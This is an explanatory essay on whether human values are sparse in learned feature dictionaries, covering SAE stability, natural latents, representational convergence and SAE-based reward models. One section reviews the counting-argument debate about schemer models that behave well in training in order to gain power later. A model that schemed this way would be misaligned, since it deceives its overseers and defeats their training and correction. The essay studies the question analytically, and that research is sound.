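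Part of the trouble was that the artificial codes contained negative numbers, which a TopK SAE doesn't allow. When Nelson and colleagues allowed them, the similarity rose to about 0.93, and adding a more powerful encoder raised it to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, however, the standard SAE scored 0.81 and the best variant 0.87, and the more powerful encoder made the results slightly worse. Agreement about which latents were active was poorer still, and even with the best variant, two SAEs shared 63% of the latents that either used for an input.

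So disagreement between seeds is compatible with a unique dictionary, but the changes that nearly eliminated it in artificial data reduced it much less in a real network. One natural explanation is that real activations lack the structure the theorems assume.

### What each design can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design contains an assumption about how concepts are laid out, and will miss concepts laid out differently. The paper derives each design's assumption from the region of activation space in which each latent is active.

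In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. Both designs therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only when it is among the k largest, which produces regions shaped like pyramids with their tips at the origin. This design suits concepts that differ in direction. But because k is the same for every input, the design also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

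Real concepts seem to violate both assumptions. Truth may have a single direction in a language model, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane, and refusal seems to have several axes. Hindupur and colleagues report that standard SAEs failed to recover concepts that broke their assumptions, in both artificial data and real activations. They propose a design, SpaDE, that allows curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. They don't claim that it is universally best, and their argument implies that no design could be.

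This result is awkward for anyone who wants a basis that nobody chose, because the data determine a dictionary only once a researcher has chosen a design. The researcher could fairly answer a charge of bias by saying that a design is a much vaguer choice than a list of features, and that nobody picks TopK to make human values look sparse, but that wouldn't make the resulting dictionary the right one.

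Circles and curves raise a further problem, because a curve has no single direction for a latent to match. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean ways for an SAE to represent a curve. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the curve and act as coordinates, or many latents can each cover one short stretch. They find that in practice SAEs do a fragmented mixture of both, which they call dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, uses temperature as an example. One latent responds to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other, and labels like these reveal little about the curve as a whole.

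Here, too, the number of weights depends on how the SAE divides things into latents. Suppose somebody's enjoyment of the weather rises steadily with the temperature. Representing this takes one weight if a single latent tracks the whole temperature scale, but dozens if every degree has its own latent. For somebody who enjoys only weather of exactly 21 degrees, the single-degree latents are ideal because one weight is enough.

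Goodfire tries to fix this problem by grouping latents by how they fire together, then examining the space each group spans. This recovered several curves in Llama 3.1 8B. A prior on values could use these groups to penalise the number of curves a person cares about instead of the number of latents. That would treat both weather lovers alike, though it wouldn't specify what shape a preference along a curve should have.

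### Giraffes and their attributes

So far we have considered whether we can find the dictionary, but a network might compute with features that don't form one.

A language model could represent a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, each of which stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. The parts of the network that look up facts about giraffes would read the giraffe direction, while the parts that work out whether someone with allergies should leave the room would read the furriness direction. Both the animal features and the attribute features would be real, in the sense that the network's computations use them.

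We can describe the network's activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. We can't add the two descriptions, because each already accounts for the whole activation and the total would be twice as large as it should be. Halving all the amounts would fix the total, but they would no longer match the amounts the network uses. An SAE has to reconstruct the activation sparsely, so it will probably use one latent for "giraffe" instead of the fifty that a giraffe's attributes might take. Representing a preference for furry animals would then take hundreds of non-zero weights.

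One of the network's computations is simple in terms of animals and another is simple in terms of attributes, and the two need not use the same features. One could argue that if a giraffe is just a particular set of attributes, the attributes are the real features and "giraffe" is a combination like "blue square". But then each of the network's facts about giraffes would involve fifty connections instead of one.

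This is a serious objection to treating an SAE's dictionary as the network's own list of concepts, but it is less of a problem for a reward model. Unlike the features in an SAE's dictionary, a reward model's features don't have to add up to the activation, so we can measure how strongly each of the thousand animals and fifty attributes is present and use all 1,050 measurements as features. The reward model for somebody who likes furry animals, and giraffes in particular, then has two non-zero weights. However, training an SAE wouldn't produce this list, so someone would have to find out which directions the different parts of the network read.

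Another objection to the idea that enough latents would eventually give a complete catalogue is that nobody has explained what makes a feature simple enough to deserve its own entry. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and a large enough SAE could have a latent for each. In the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every data point. Its codes would be as sparse as possible, but a reward model built on it would have to learn the value of each data point separately and could not generalize to new ones.

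A system can also act on a distinction without having a feature for it. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search of millions of positions, and store nothing that corresponds to the reason. A language model might likewise give fair answers because of many small tendencies, none of which represents fairness. If people are sometimes fair in this way too, there may be nothing in their heads for a "fairness" latent to match. Some values are probably like this, though nobody knows how many.

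### Which features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that sparse data can single out one dictionary. They assume that each of a network's activations combines at most K "atomic" features from a fixed list, and that every combination of K features occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Under a further condition that keeps codes recoverable, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

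They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word on most days, but a tree in a field then becomes a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words where "tree" would be enough. If trees and sidewalks also turn up separately, it is better to have a word for each.

The theorem assumes that features vary in strength, but the colours and shapes in this example are either on or off. The nine-latent dictionary is therefore not a counterexample, even though it uses one active latent where the six-latent dictionary uses two. Whether "blue square" latents are real features or by-products of training therefore depends partly on how much the features in real networks vary in strength.

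Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atomic features should still find the most common ones if it allows the right number of active latents. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, at Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the median share was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

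They also respond to Leask and colleagues. In one series of SAEs, the smallest had a latent for names that start with "a". The medium-sized ones had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and so on instead, and the largest had both the general latent and the specific ones. This splitting disappeared when the researchers allowed more latents to be active at once in the smaller SAEs. So some of the combinations in earlier SAEs may have arisen because too few latents could be active at a time.

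These results look hard to square with an overlap of 30% between seeds, but they are probably compatible. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, which is only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. There could easily be a core of common features that nearly every SAE finds, and a long tail that depends on the seed. (Peng and colleagues didn't test seeds by themselves, and they studied a different kind of model.)

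A stable core would be useful for describing values, but "common" here means common in the training text, and how often a feature appears in text has little to do with how much it matters to someone. For example, a person may care more about the treatment of one endangered language than about anything in the core.

There is a subtler gap between what the theorem fixes and what a prior on values needs. Suppose one feature is always active when another is, as "pet" is when the text is about a pet dog. Write z_P and z_D for the amounts of "pet" and "dog", and a_P and a_D for their directions. For any positive number c,

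z_P·a_P + z_D·a_D = (z_P + c·z_D)·a_P + z_D·(a_D − c·a_P).

The right-hand side is another code for the same activation, with the same number of latents, each active on exactly the same texts as before. Peng and colleagues reasonably treat the two versions as equivalent. But suppose a person's reward is z_P, meaning they care only about how strongly a text involves pets. This reward has one non-zero weight in the original code but two in the new code, where it equals the new amount of "pet" minus c times the amount of "dog". With a hundred kinds of pet, it could have 101 non-zero weights. The data can therefore determine when every feature is active without determining whether the person's values are sparse.

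Other researchers have tried to make SAEs more stable by changing their design. Archetypal SAEs only allow directions that are averages of data points. Nelson and colleagues report that this makes the dictionaries from different runs more alike. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the data using only its own latents. This encourages the SAE to keep general features like "pet" when it learns specific ones like "dog".

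Such designs are useful, but stability alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is the right one, because a constraint can make every run produce the same wrong dictionary. PCA, for example, gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, and few people think those directions are the concepts a network uses.

Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations and choosing its size to suit the task. Someone who wants to predict a person's choices can do this without assuming that a true dictionary exists, by fitting the reward on dictionaries of different sizes and seeds and seeing where the predictions differ. The learners with six and nine latents agreed about squares, but one gave the blue circle an 88% chance of being chosen over the red circle and the other gave it 50%. Asking the person a few questions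 about circles would show which dictionary predicts their choices better, although a different dictionary might be better for the next person.

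## Candidates for a privileged representation of values

If different feature dictionaries suit different people, we could take the features from the person whose values we want to describe. We could also use features that many different learners discover, or those that the learner's architecture makes easy. Any of these choices would give "simple values" a definite meaning without anyone trying out features until the values looked sparse.

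### The valuer's own concepts

A person can prefer one situation to another only if they represent some difference between them. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values can hardly have been about quantum fields as such. *The Pointers Problem* concludes that human values are functions of latent variables in each person's model of the world. A latent variable here is something a model infers instead of observing directly, such as a tree or a stranger's happiness, and is unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. On this view, the right representation for someone's values is the one their own world model uses.

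People enjoyed food for millennia without understanding its chemistry, but they could taste the difference between good food and bad, so they did represent flavour, if not molecules. Food is therefore not a counterexample to the argument if a person's concepts include whatever they perceive, much of which they can't put into words. Even then, the argument shows only that people's values can be expressed in their own terms, and the expression could still be very long.

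Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, goes further and argues that the way a person divides up the possibilities is itself part of what they value. The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes meat and dairy should be kept apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something different. Aronowitz calls such a division of situations and actions a state space.

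A state space can merely reflect values, as it would in a robot designed to walk through hedge mazes. We would first decide what to reward, then pick the division of the maze that gives the best plans for the least computation. We could guess the robot's job from its map, but we would learn nothing that we didn't already know from the reward. Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have other causes. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers, unlike German speakers, tended to press it when something changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Masha's division comes from values she has given up. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent about mixing meat and dairy, and could become consistent by changing either her explicit values or her way of planning.

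The experiment shows that people's divisions don't all come from their current rewards, but it doesn't show that French speakers care about changes of direction. Masha is a more convincing example of a link with values, but she is imaginary. Aronowitz found no studies of whether past values survive in people's state spaces.

If Aronowitz is right, a person's own concepts already contain information about their values. Suppose Masha considers only meat meals and dairy meals, and chooses between them by taste. A learner that uses her options needs one non-zero weight, on taste. A learner that uses the whole menu also needs a negative weight on mixing meat and dairy, to account for her never ordering a cheeseburger. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the first description looks simpler because the rule about mixing has moved from the weights into the list of options, just as a change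 of basis can move information from the weights into the axes. A fair measure of simplicity would have to count the information in both the weights and the list of options.

We would also need some way to find out what a person's concepts are. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that how easily people learn something depends on the operations their minds already have, so formal simplicity is a poor guide to it. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than that it contains two copies of the same shape, although symmetry requires the extra operation of flipping one copy. Seven-month-old babies can pick up the repetition in made-up words like "ledidi" and recognise it in new syllables. Yet adults fail to learn the same kind of pattern when it is made of nouns and verbs, as in "town, leg, choose" (noun, noun, verb), even though they know which words are nouns and can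 learn other rules about them.

Endress argues that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help, because a program that multiplies is longer than one that adds in a language whose only command is addition, but not in a language with commands for both. As with r₁ and r₂, the order depends on the language, so we can't say which of two learning problems is simpler for people until we know which operations people start with.

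Endress mentions that one could also infer the operations from what people find easy. For values, a researcher could teach some people the concept "helpful" and others the concept "helpedient", using invented labels and the same number of examples, and compare how fast they learn. That would be evidence about people's concepts that doesn't depend on anyone hoping for sparse values. But the results might differ by domain. Animals easily learn to associate a taste with sickness and a sound with pain, but find it much harder to associate a taste with pain or a sound with sickness. People may likewise have one set of basic concepts for food and another for money.

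### What a human-like representation is worth

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner benefits from representing similarities as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, and judged how similar the actions were.

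Each artificial agent had a fixed table of similarities between the actions and predicted similar rewards for similar actions. The tables came from 20 language models. The agent trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step it chose one of ten actions and received roughly that action's rating as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The closer an agent's similarities were to people's, the better it usually did on the new actions. The rank correlation was 0.63 for morality and between 0.23 and 0.61 for eight other qualities. Difficulty was the exception, at −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much on what counts as difficult.

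The results on safety are more mixed, and none of the correlations was strong. For six of the ten qualities, agents with more human-like similarities made fewer bad choices (actions rated below 50) during practice. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, they made slightly more.

In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues compared people's similarities with a table based only on the length of each description. They also added length as a reward to be learned. These are some of the results from the practice phase:

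| Reward to learn | Average reward, people's similarities | Average reward, length similarities | Bad choices, people's similarities | Bad choices, length similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 70.2 | 80.4 | 72 | 31 |
| Morality | 80.0 | 44.1 | 38 | 594 |
| Fairness | 94.4 | 45.7 | 15 | 530 |

The table of people's similarity judgments helps the agent learn what people care about, but a different table is better for learning length. This is good evidence that the representation matters, but weaker evidence that the valuer's concepts are a privileged starting point. People may have judged two actions similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case the table already contained some of the moral ratings the agent was supposed to learn. This overlap would not surprise Aronowitz, but it should surprise anyone who wanted to keep the vocabulary separate from the values.

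### When the concepts change

The ratings in that experiment were averages over 20 people, and the result for difficulty suggests that averaging can hide differences between them. A learner could use each person's own concepts instead, but those also change, sometimes because the person learns that the world isn't as they thought.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

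The proposed remedy is to find a pair of translations between the old model and the new one, one in each direction, that make each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible. We then score each new state by the old states it translates into. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four squares and discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

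If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would make the fourth of the five squares worth 1 and the third worth about 0.5. The reward would go from one non-zero entry to two, although the agent had only learned something about corridors. So a reward that is sparse in a person's concepts may stop being sparse when those concepts improve. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

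Sometimes a value has no counterpart in the representation it is being translated into. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. A learner that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the thing the person cares about. People who stop believing in ghosts often come to care about something related, such as honouring the dead, but their old concepts don't determine what that will be.

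### Structure that many learners find

Perhaps the world contains patterns that any competent learner would pick out. These patterns resemble David Lewis's natural properties, except that they qualify by being useful to learners, so temperature and trees can count even if they are far from fundamental physics.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when two learners' concepts are guaranteed to match. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas. Each of them explains the connection between the chunks with a latent variable. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

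- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it in either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other.

By the theorem, a natural latent Λ is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses, provided that variable also meets the mediation condition, so Bob has enough information to work out Λ. This is because each chunk carries the information in Λ, and anything the chunks share must pass through Bob's variable.

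Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more to learn from X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that approximate versions of the conditions give approximate guarantees. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same for another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

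This improves on appeals to what seems natural, because the conditions don't refer to anyone's vocabulary. However, natural latents do not always exist, and Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. It is especially doubtful that natural latents exist for values. A person's kindness may be close to a natural latent, since it shows in what they do on many days. But whether a particular remark was cruel may depend on what the speaker knew, what the listener feared and what had happened between them, and none of these alone reveals the answer.

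Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't determine its coordinates. If temperature is a natural latent, so is its cube, and so is a table that gives every temperature an arbitrary code number. "A function of Bob's variable" allows functions of any complexity. Alice and Bob can therefore share every natural latent and still disagree about whether a reward is a simple function of them.

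### Whether neural networks converge

The other reason to believe in shared structure is experimental. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. They reported, for example, that better language models organise captions more like how vision models organise the matching pictures.

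*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this was an artefact. Some similarity measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level.

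They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, a popular measure that compares all the relations between items at once, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. So better models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

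Vision and language models also agree only modestly about which items are neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 pictures in a vision model with the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the best pair of layers shown shared an average of 1.4 neighbours out of ten, against about 0.1 by chance. With cleaner and more informative captions, the best pairs of models shared more than three. Two vision models or two language models shared about five.

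Earlier in 2026, Sophia Koepke and colleagues had reported that the link between ability and convergence did not extend to newer language models. Herbst and colleagues found that it did when the captions were detailed, with a correlation of 0.66 between convergence and scores on a general knowledge test. They found no significant correlation with scores on mathematical word problems. Convergence may therefore be mostly limited to things that can appear in a picture, which gives less reason to expect it for concepts such as fairness or loyalty.

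It also does not seem to extend to what models do with their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' representations were very similar before the models reached a decision (a CKA of 0.875) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even similar internal structures would not be enough to show that two networks represent the same things.

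A more basic problem is that these measures can't identify a basis in which values are sparse. Rotating all of a network's activations by 45 degrees leaves every distance, every nearest neighbour and linear CKA unchanged. Two networks could therefore get perfect scores on all these measures even if a reward with one non-zero weight in the first had a thousand in the second. Sparse autoencoders do pick out particular directions, but many of these differ from one random seed to the next. Agreement about neighbours can instead support a prior on which similar situations have similar rewards, like the one Wynn and colleagues gave their agents.

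### Good for prediction, bad for values

Even if all these difficulties went away and every capable learner ended up with the same concepts, those would be the concepts that are useful for prediction, and people's values may be complicated in those terms. For example, someone might own their grandmother's gold ring and an exact copy of it. The two rings have the same weight, shine and melting point, so a learner that only predicts how rings behave has no reason to distinguish them, but the owner may care only about which one was their grandmother's.

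A defender could rightly reply that the distinction helps to predict the owner, who would be upset to lose one ring and not the other. A learner trained on enough human conversation would probably have a concept of heirlooms, but it would get that concept from data about people and what they care about. The more the shared structure comes from human behaviour, the less it differs from the valuers' own concepts.

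### The learner's architecture as a language

The architecture of a neural network is rather like a programming language, with the weights as the program. If we pick the weights at random, some functions turn up far more often than others, just as random bits run as a program are more likely to produce a string that has a short program.

Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ such functions. They estimated each function's complexity by how well the list of its 128 outputs could be compressed. In ordinary networks with random weights, simple functions were much more common than complex ones.

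The strength of the bias matters because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and complex functions don't dominate merely because there are so many of them. Mingard and colleagues found a bias of about this strength. When they started the networks with much larger weights, which makes the output change erratically with the input, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse. They could accurately predict which functions training would find from the initial bias and how well each function fitted the data.

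This candidate is attractive partly because it applies whether or not anyone endorses it. A developer who trains a network to predict people's choices is already using its prior.

### Counting goals

The same bias is central to a dispute about what AI systems will want. Some researchers worry about schemers, models that behave well in training because this will help them gain power later. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to do this, and only a few goals are the ones its developers intended. According to the counting argument, a model that behaves well in training is therefore fairly likely to be a schemer. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes a strict version of the argument, which spreads probability evenly over the goals, from a "hazy" version, in which the large number of goals that lead to scheming is only a reason to give scheming substantial weight.

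In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Imagine training a network on 100 of the 128 inputs from the previous example. About 268 million functions (2²⁸) fit the training data perfectly, and only one is right about all of the other 28 inputs. If we counted functions, we would expect the network to do no better than guessing on new inputs, but real networks often do much better.

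Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one. The probability this rule gives depends on how we list the possibilities. If the list is "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability of a schemer is a half. If we replace "schemer" with a million separate long-term goals, it is nearly one. This is Goodman's problem again, with goals in place of colours. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate component that is its goal. If it doesn't, there may be no goals to count.

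Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has defended the counting argument, answered that we should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones, so counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. It also avoids the choice between lists of goals. The answer seems right, but it makes the argument depend on which goals correspond to the most settings in a particular architecture, rather than on the number of goals alone. We can't learn which goals those are from the success of ordinary networks.

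Carlsmith considers whether schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, and notes that "simpler" could mean different things. It could mean that the model's algorithm can be rewritten as a shorter program, which requires choosing a programming language. It could also mean that the algorithm uses fewer of the network's parameters, leaving more for other work. Some people call a goal simple just because training favours it, which makes it trivial that training favours simple goals.

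Carlsmith expects the effect to be small because a capable model needs concepts such as honesty and money to understand the world anyway, so a goal only has to point to one of them. If the model has a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to point to any one, which is a negligible saving for a model with billions of parameters. That argument is persuasive if simplicity helps by freeing up parameters. But if each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, as in the Solomonoff prior, a difference of 20 bits amounts to odds of about a million to one. The small number of bits therefore doesn't show that the effect is small until someone measures how strongly training penalises a longer pointer.

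A more obvious drawback of using the architecture to represent human values is that it has nothing to do with the person. Length may be easy for a network to compute and helpfulness hard, but that is a fact about networks. The bias also depends on how the data is encoded. If we permuted the 128 inputs by a fixed rule before feeding them to the network, it would favour a different set of functions just as strongly. Networks do well on ordinary images and text partly because people encode them in ways that suit the networks. Nobody has shown that such encodings also suit human values.

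### Which ring to save

The three candidates can give different results even for a single drawer of rings. Suppose the owner of the grandmother's ring doesn't have the copy yet, but has several other rings from various people. Each morning the owner photographs the rings in black and white and picks the grandmother's ring to wear. It is the only gold ring in the drawer, and it always comes out brightest in the photograph.

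The choices fit a reward for wearing the grandmother's ring, a reward for wearing gold, and a reward for wearing whatever looks brightest. Which of these is simplest depends on the representation:

- The owner sorts the rings by who gave them. In that division, "my grandmother's" is a single label, while "gold" would need a note about the metal of each gift.
- Learners that study how rings behave would find the metal. A ring's colour and its density each reveal whether it is gold, and they are related mainly because both depend on the metal, so "gold" is close to a natural latent. To pick out the grandmother's ring, they would have to describe its scratches or trace its history.
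- A small network that sees only the photographs can compute brightness by adding up the pixels. To recognise gold in black and white, it would have to find and read the hallmark.

Now there is a fire, and an assistant can save only one of three rings. The grandmother's ring is covered in soot. A gold ring, delivered from a shop that morning, is in the shade, and a silver ring is under a bright lamp. An assistant that used the owner's division would save the grandmother's ring, one that used the shared structure would save the gold ring, and one that relied on the small network's bias would save the silver ring.

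Most people would trust the first assistant, because the owner's loss is what matters. But the assistant could not have learned how the owner divides up the rings from the morning choices alone. It would need other evidence, such as the owner asking which ring was the grandmother's, or the owner's reaction to the offer of an exact copy. If the owner happily took the copy and sold the original, sorting the rings by giver was probably just a way to keep the drawer tidy.

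## Reward models built on learned features

The assistant in the fire example needed to know how the owner sorted the rings. Developers of language models rarely know that much about the people they serve, but they can record a model's activations. Several groups have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to turn those activations into features for a reward model. These reward models can be accurate and partly interpretable. There is much less evidence about whether anyone's values are sparse in the learned features.

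### From a hidden state to a reward

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of activations, its hidden state. The usual way to build a reward model on a learned dictionary goes like this:

1. Train an SAE on hidden states from one layer, using a large collection of text.
2. Run the language model on a prompt followed by a candidate answer, and take the hidden state h of the last token.
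3. Encode it as a sparse code, z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)).
4. Compute the reward r = w·z. The weights w form the model's head.
5. Choose the weights that best predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with or without an L1 penalty.

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and ask another language model what the texts have in common.

The SAE guarantees that the code z is sparse, so only a few latents contribute to the reward of any one answer. But the claim that values are sparse means that most of the weights w are zero. An SAE with 65,536 latents, 192 of them active at a time, gives every answer a sparse code even if all 65,536 weights are nonzero.

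### SARM and SparseRM

SARM, the reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, follows this recipe closely. The researchers trained SAEs on a layer halfway through a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, hoping for latents that respond to whole sentences. They then attached a linear head and trained it on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs.

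On RewardBench 2, which tests factuality, safety, mathematics and other skills, the largest SARM scored 73.6, while an ordinary reward model built on a Llama model of 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. SARM has only 4.3 billion parameters because it drops the upper layers. Replacing its trained encoder with a randomly initialised one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the SAE's training did help. The researchers don't report results for an ordinary head on the same layer with no SAE, which would have been a more informative control.

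People can also inspect and adjust the head. A latent for harmful advice had a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming had a positive weight. Multiplying the weight on one safety latent by a constant raised the rewards for safe answers to safety questions and barely changed other rewards.

However, the labels are less precise than they appear. GPT-4o described one latent as concerning privacy and ethics, but one of that latent's three examples is a polite invitation to ask more questions. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both the programming latent and a latent labelled as general advice.

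This basis may not be independent of people's values. The researchers froze the SAE's encoder but kept training the layers below it on the preference data. Those layers determine what activates each latent, so the preferences could change the features. If they did, even a very sparse head would be weak evidence about people's values.

*SparseRM* avoids this by leaving the language model alone and using ready-made SAEs. For each latent, the researchers compared how often it was active in preferred and in rejected answers, and they kept the 128 latents most typical of each. Instead of the latents' activations, they used the projections of the hidden state onto those 256 dictionary directions, and a small network turned these numbers into a score. They trained it on 1,000 labelled examples for each task. The accuracies with Gemma 2 9B were:

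| Input to the head | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (attacks) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| "Random directions" | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The random directions came within three points of the selected ones on every task, though the researchers don't explain how they picked the random ones. The whole hidden state did at least as well as any selection from it. Random directions also did surprisingly well in the tests of Decomposed Reward Models.

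The evidence for the selected directions comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers used reward models to filter a language model's answers, then trained the language model on the answers that remained. Reward models built on the selected directions led to better results than those built on the whole hidden state, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that dense features are more sensitive to the difference between the original data and the language model's answers. That is plausible, but the gains are small, and the researchers report only the best of five rounds of training.

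### Reading and editing preference data

A learned dictionary can also help people see what the preference data contains. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the models' activations. They ranked the latents by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety.

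Li and colleagues used these latents to decide which training pairs to edit. Flipping the labels on the 5% of pairs with the highest safety scores cut the smaller reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Flipping a random 5% barely changed safety accuracy. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2%. So the latents identify the pairs that matter for safety, but Li and colleagues never fitted a reward on the latents themselves.

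Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, came closer to testing how much a few features can explain. They used a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained an SAE on the differences. They trained a separate SAE for each of seven preference datasets, each with only 32 latents, about four of which were active per pair.

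A logistic regression on these latents predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766, so the latents captured about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. They also captured 84% of what the full embeddings could predict, so much of the loss occurred before the SAE was applied. When people explained their choices in writing, at least one of the four active latents matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive latents.

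The method also exposed preferences that a developer would probably not want to copy. In data from LMArena, a site where people vote between models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often preferred unsafe content. In Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators mostly describe themselves as politically centre or left, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues think these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

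Researchers can choose a dictionary's size, layer and random seed, and the four projects differ in how much they checked these choices:

| | Size | Layer | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 8 to 32 times the hidden state; scores from 62.5 to 63.9 | five layers; scores from 36.2 to 64.2 | no |
| SparseRM | no | several | no |
| SAFER | not in the main experiments | not in the main experiments | not in the main experiments |
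| Movva and colleagues | 16 to 128 latents; no gain in AUC from more | a different embedding model instead | two runs on one dataset |

(One of the SARM figures may be a copying error, since the results for the last layer and the largest dictionary are nearly identical in every column.)

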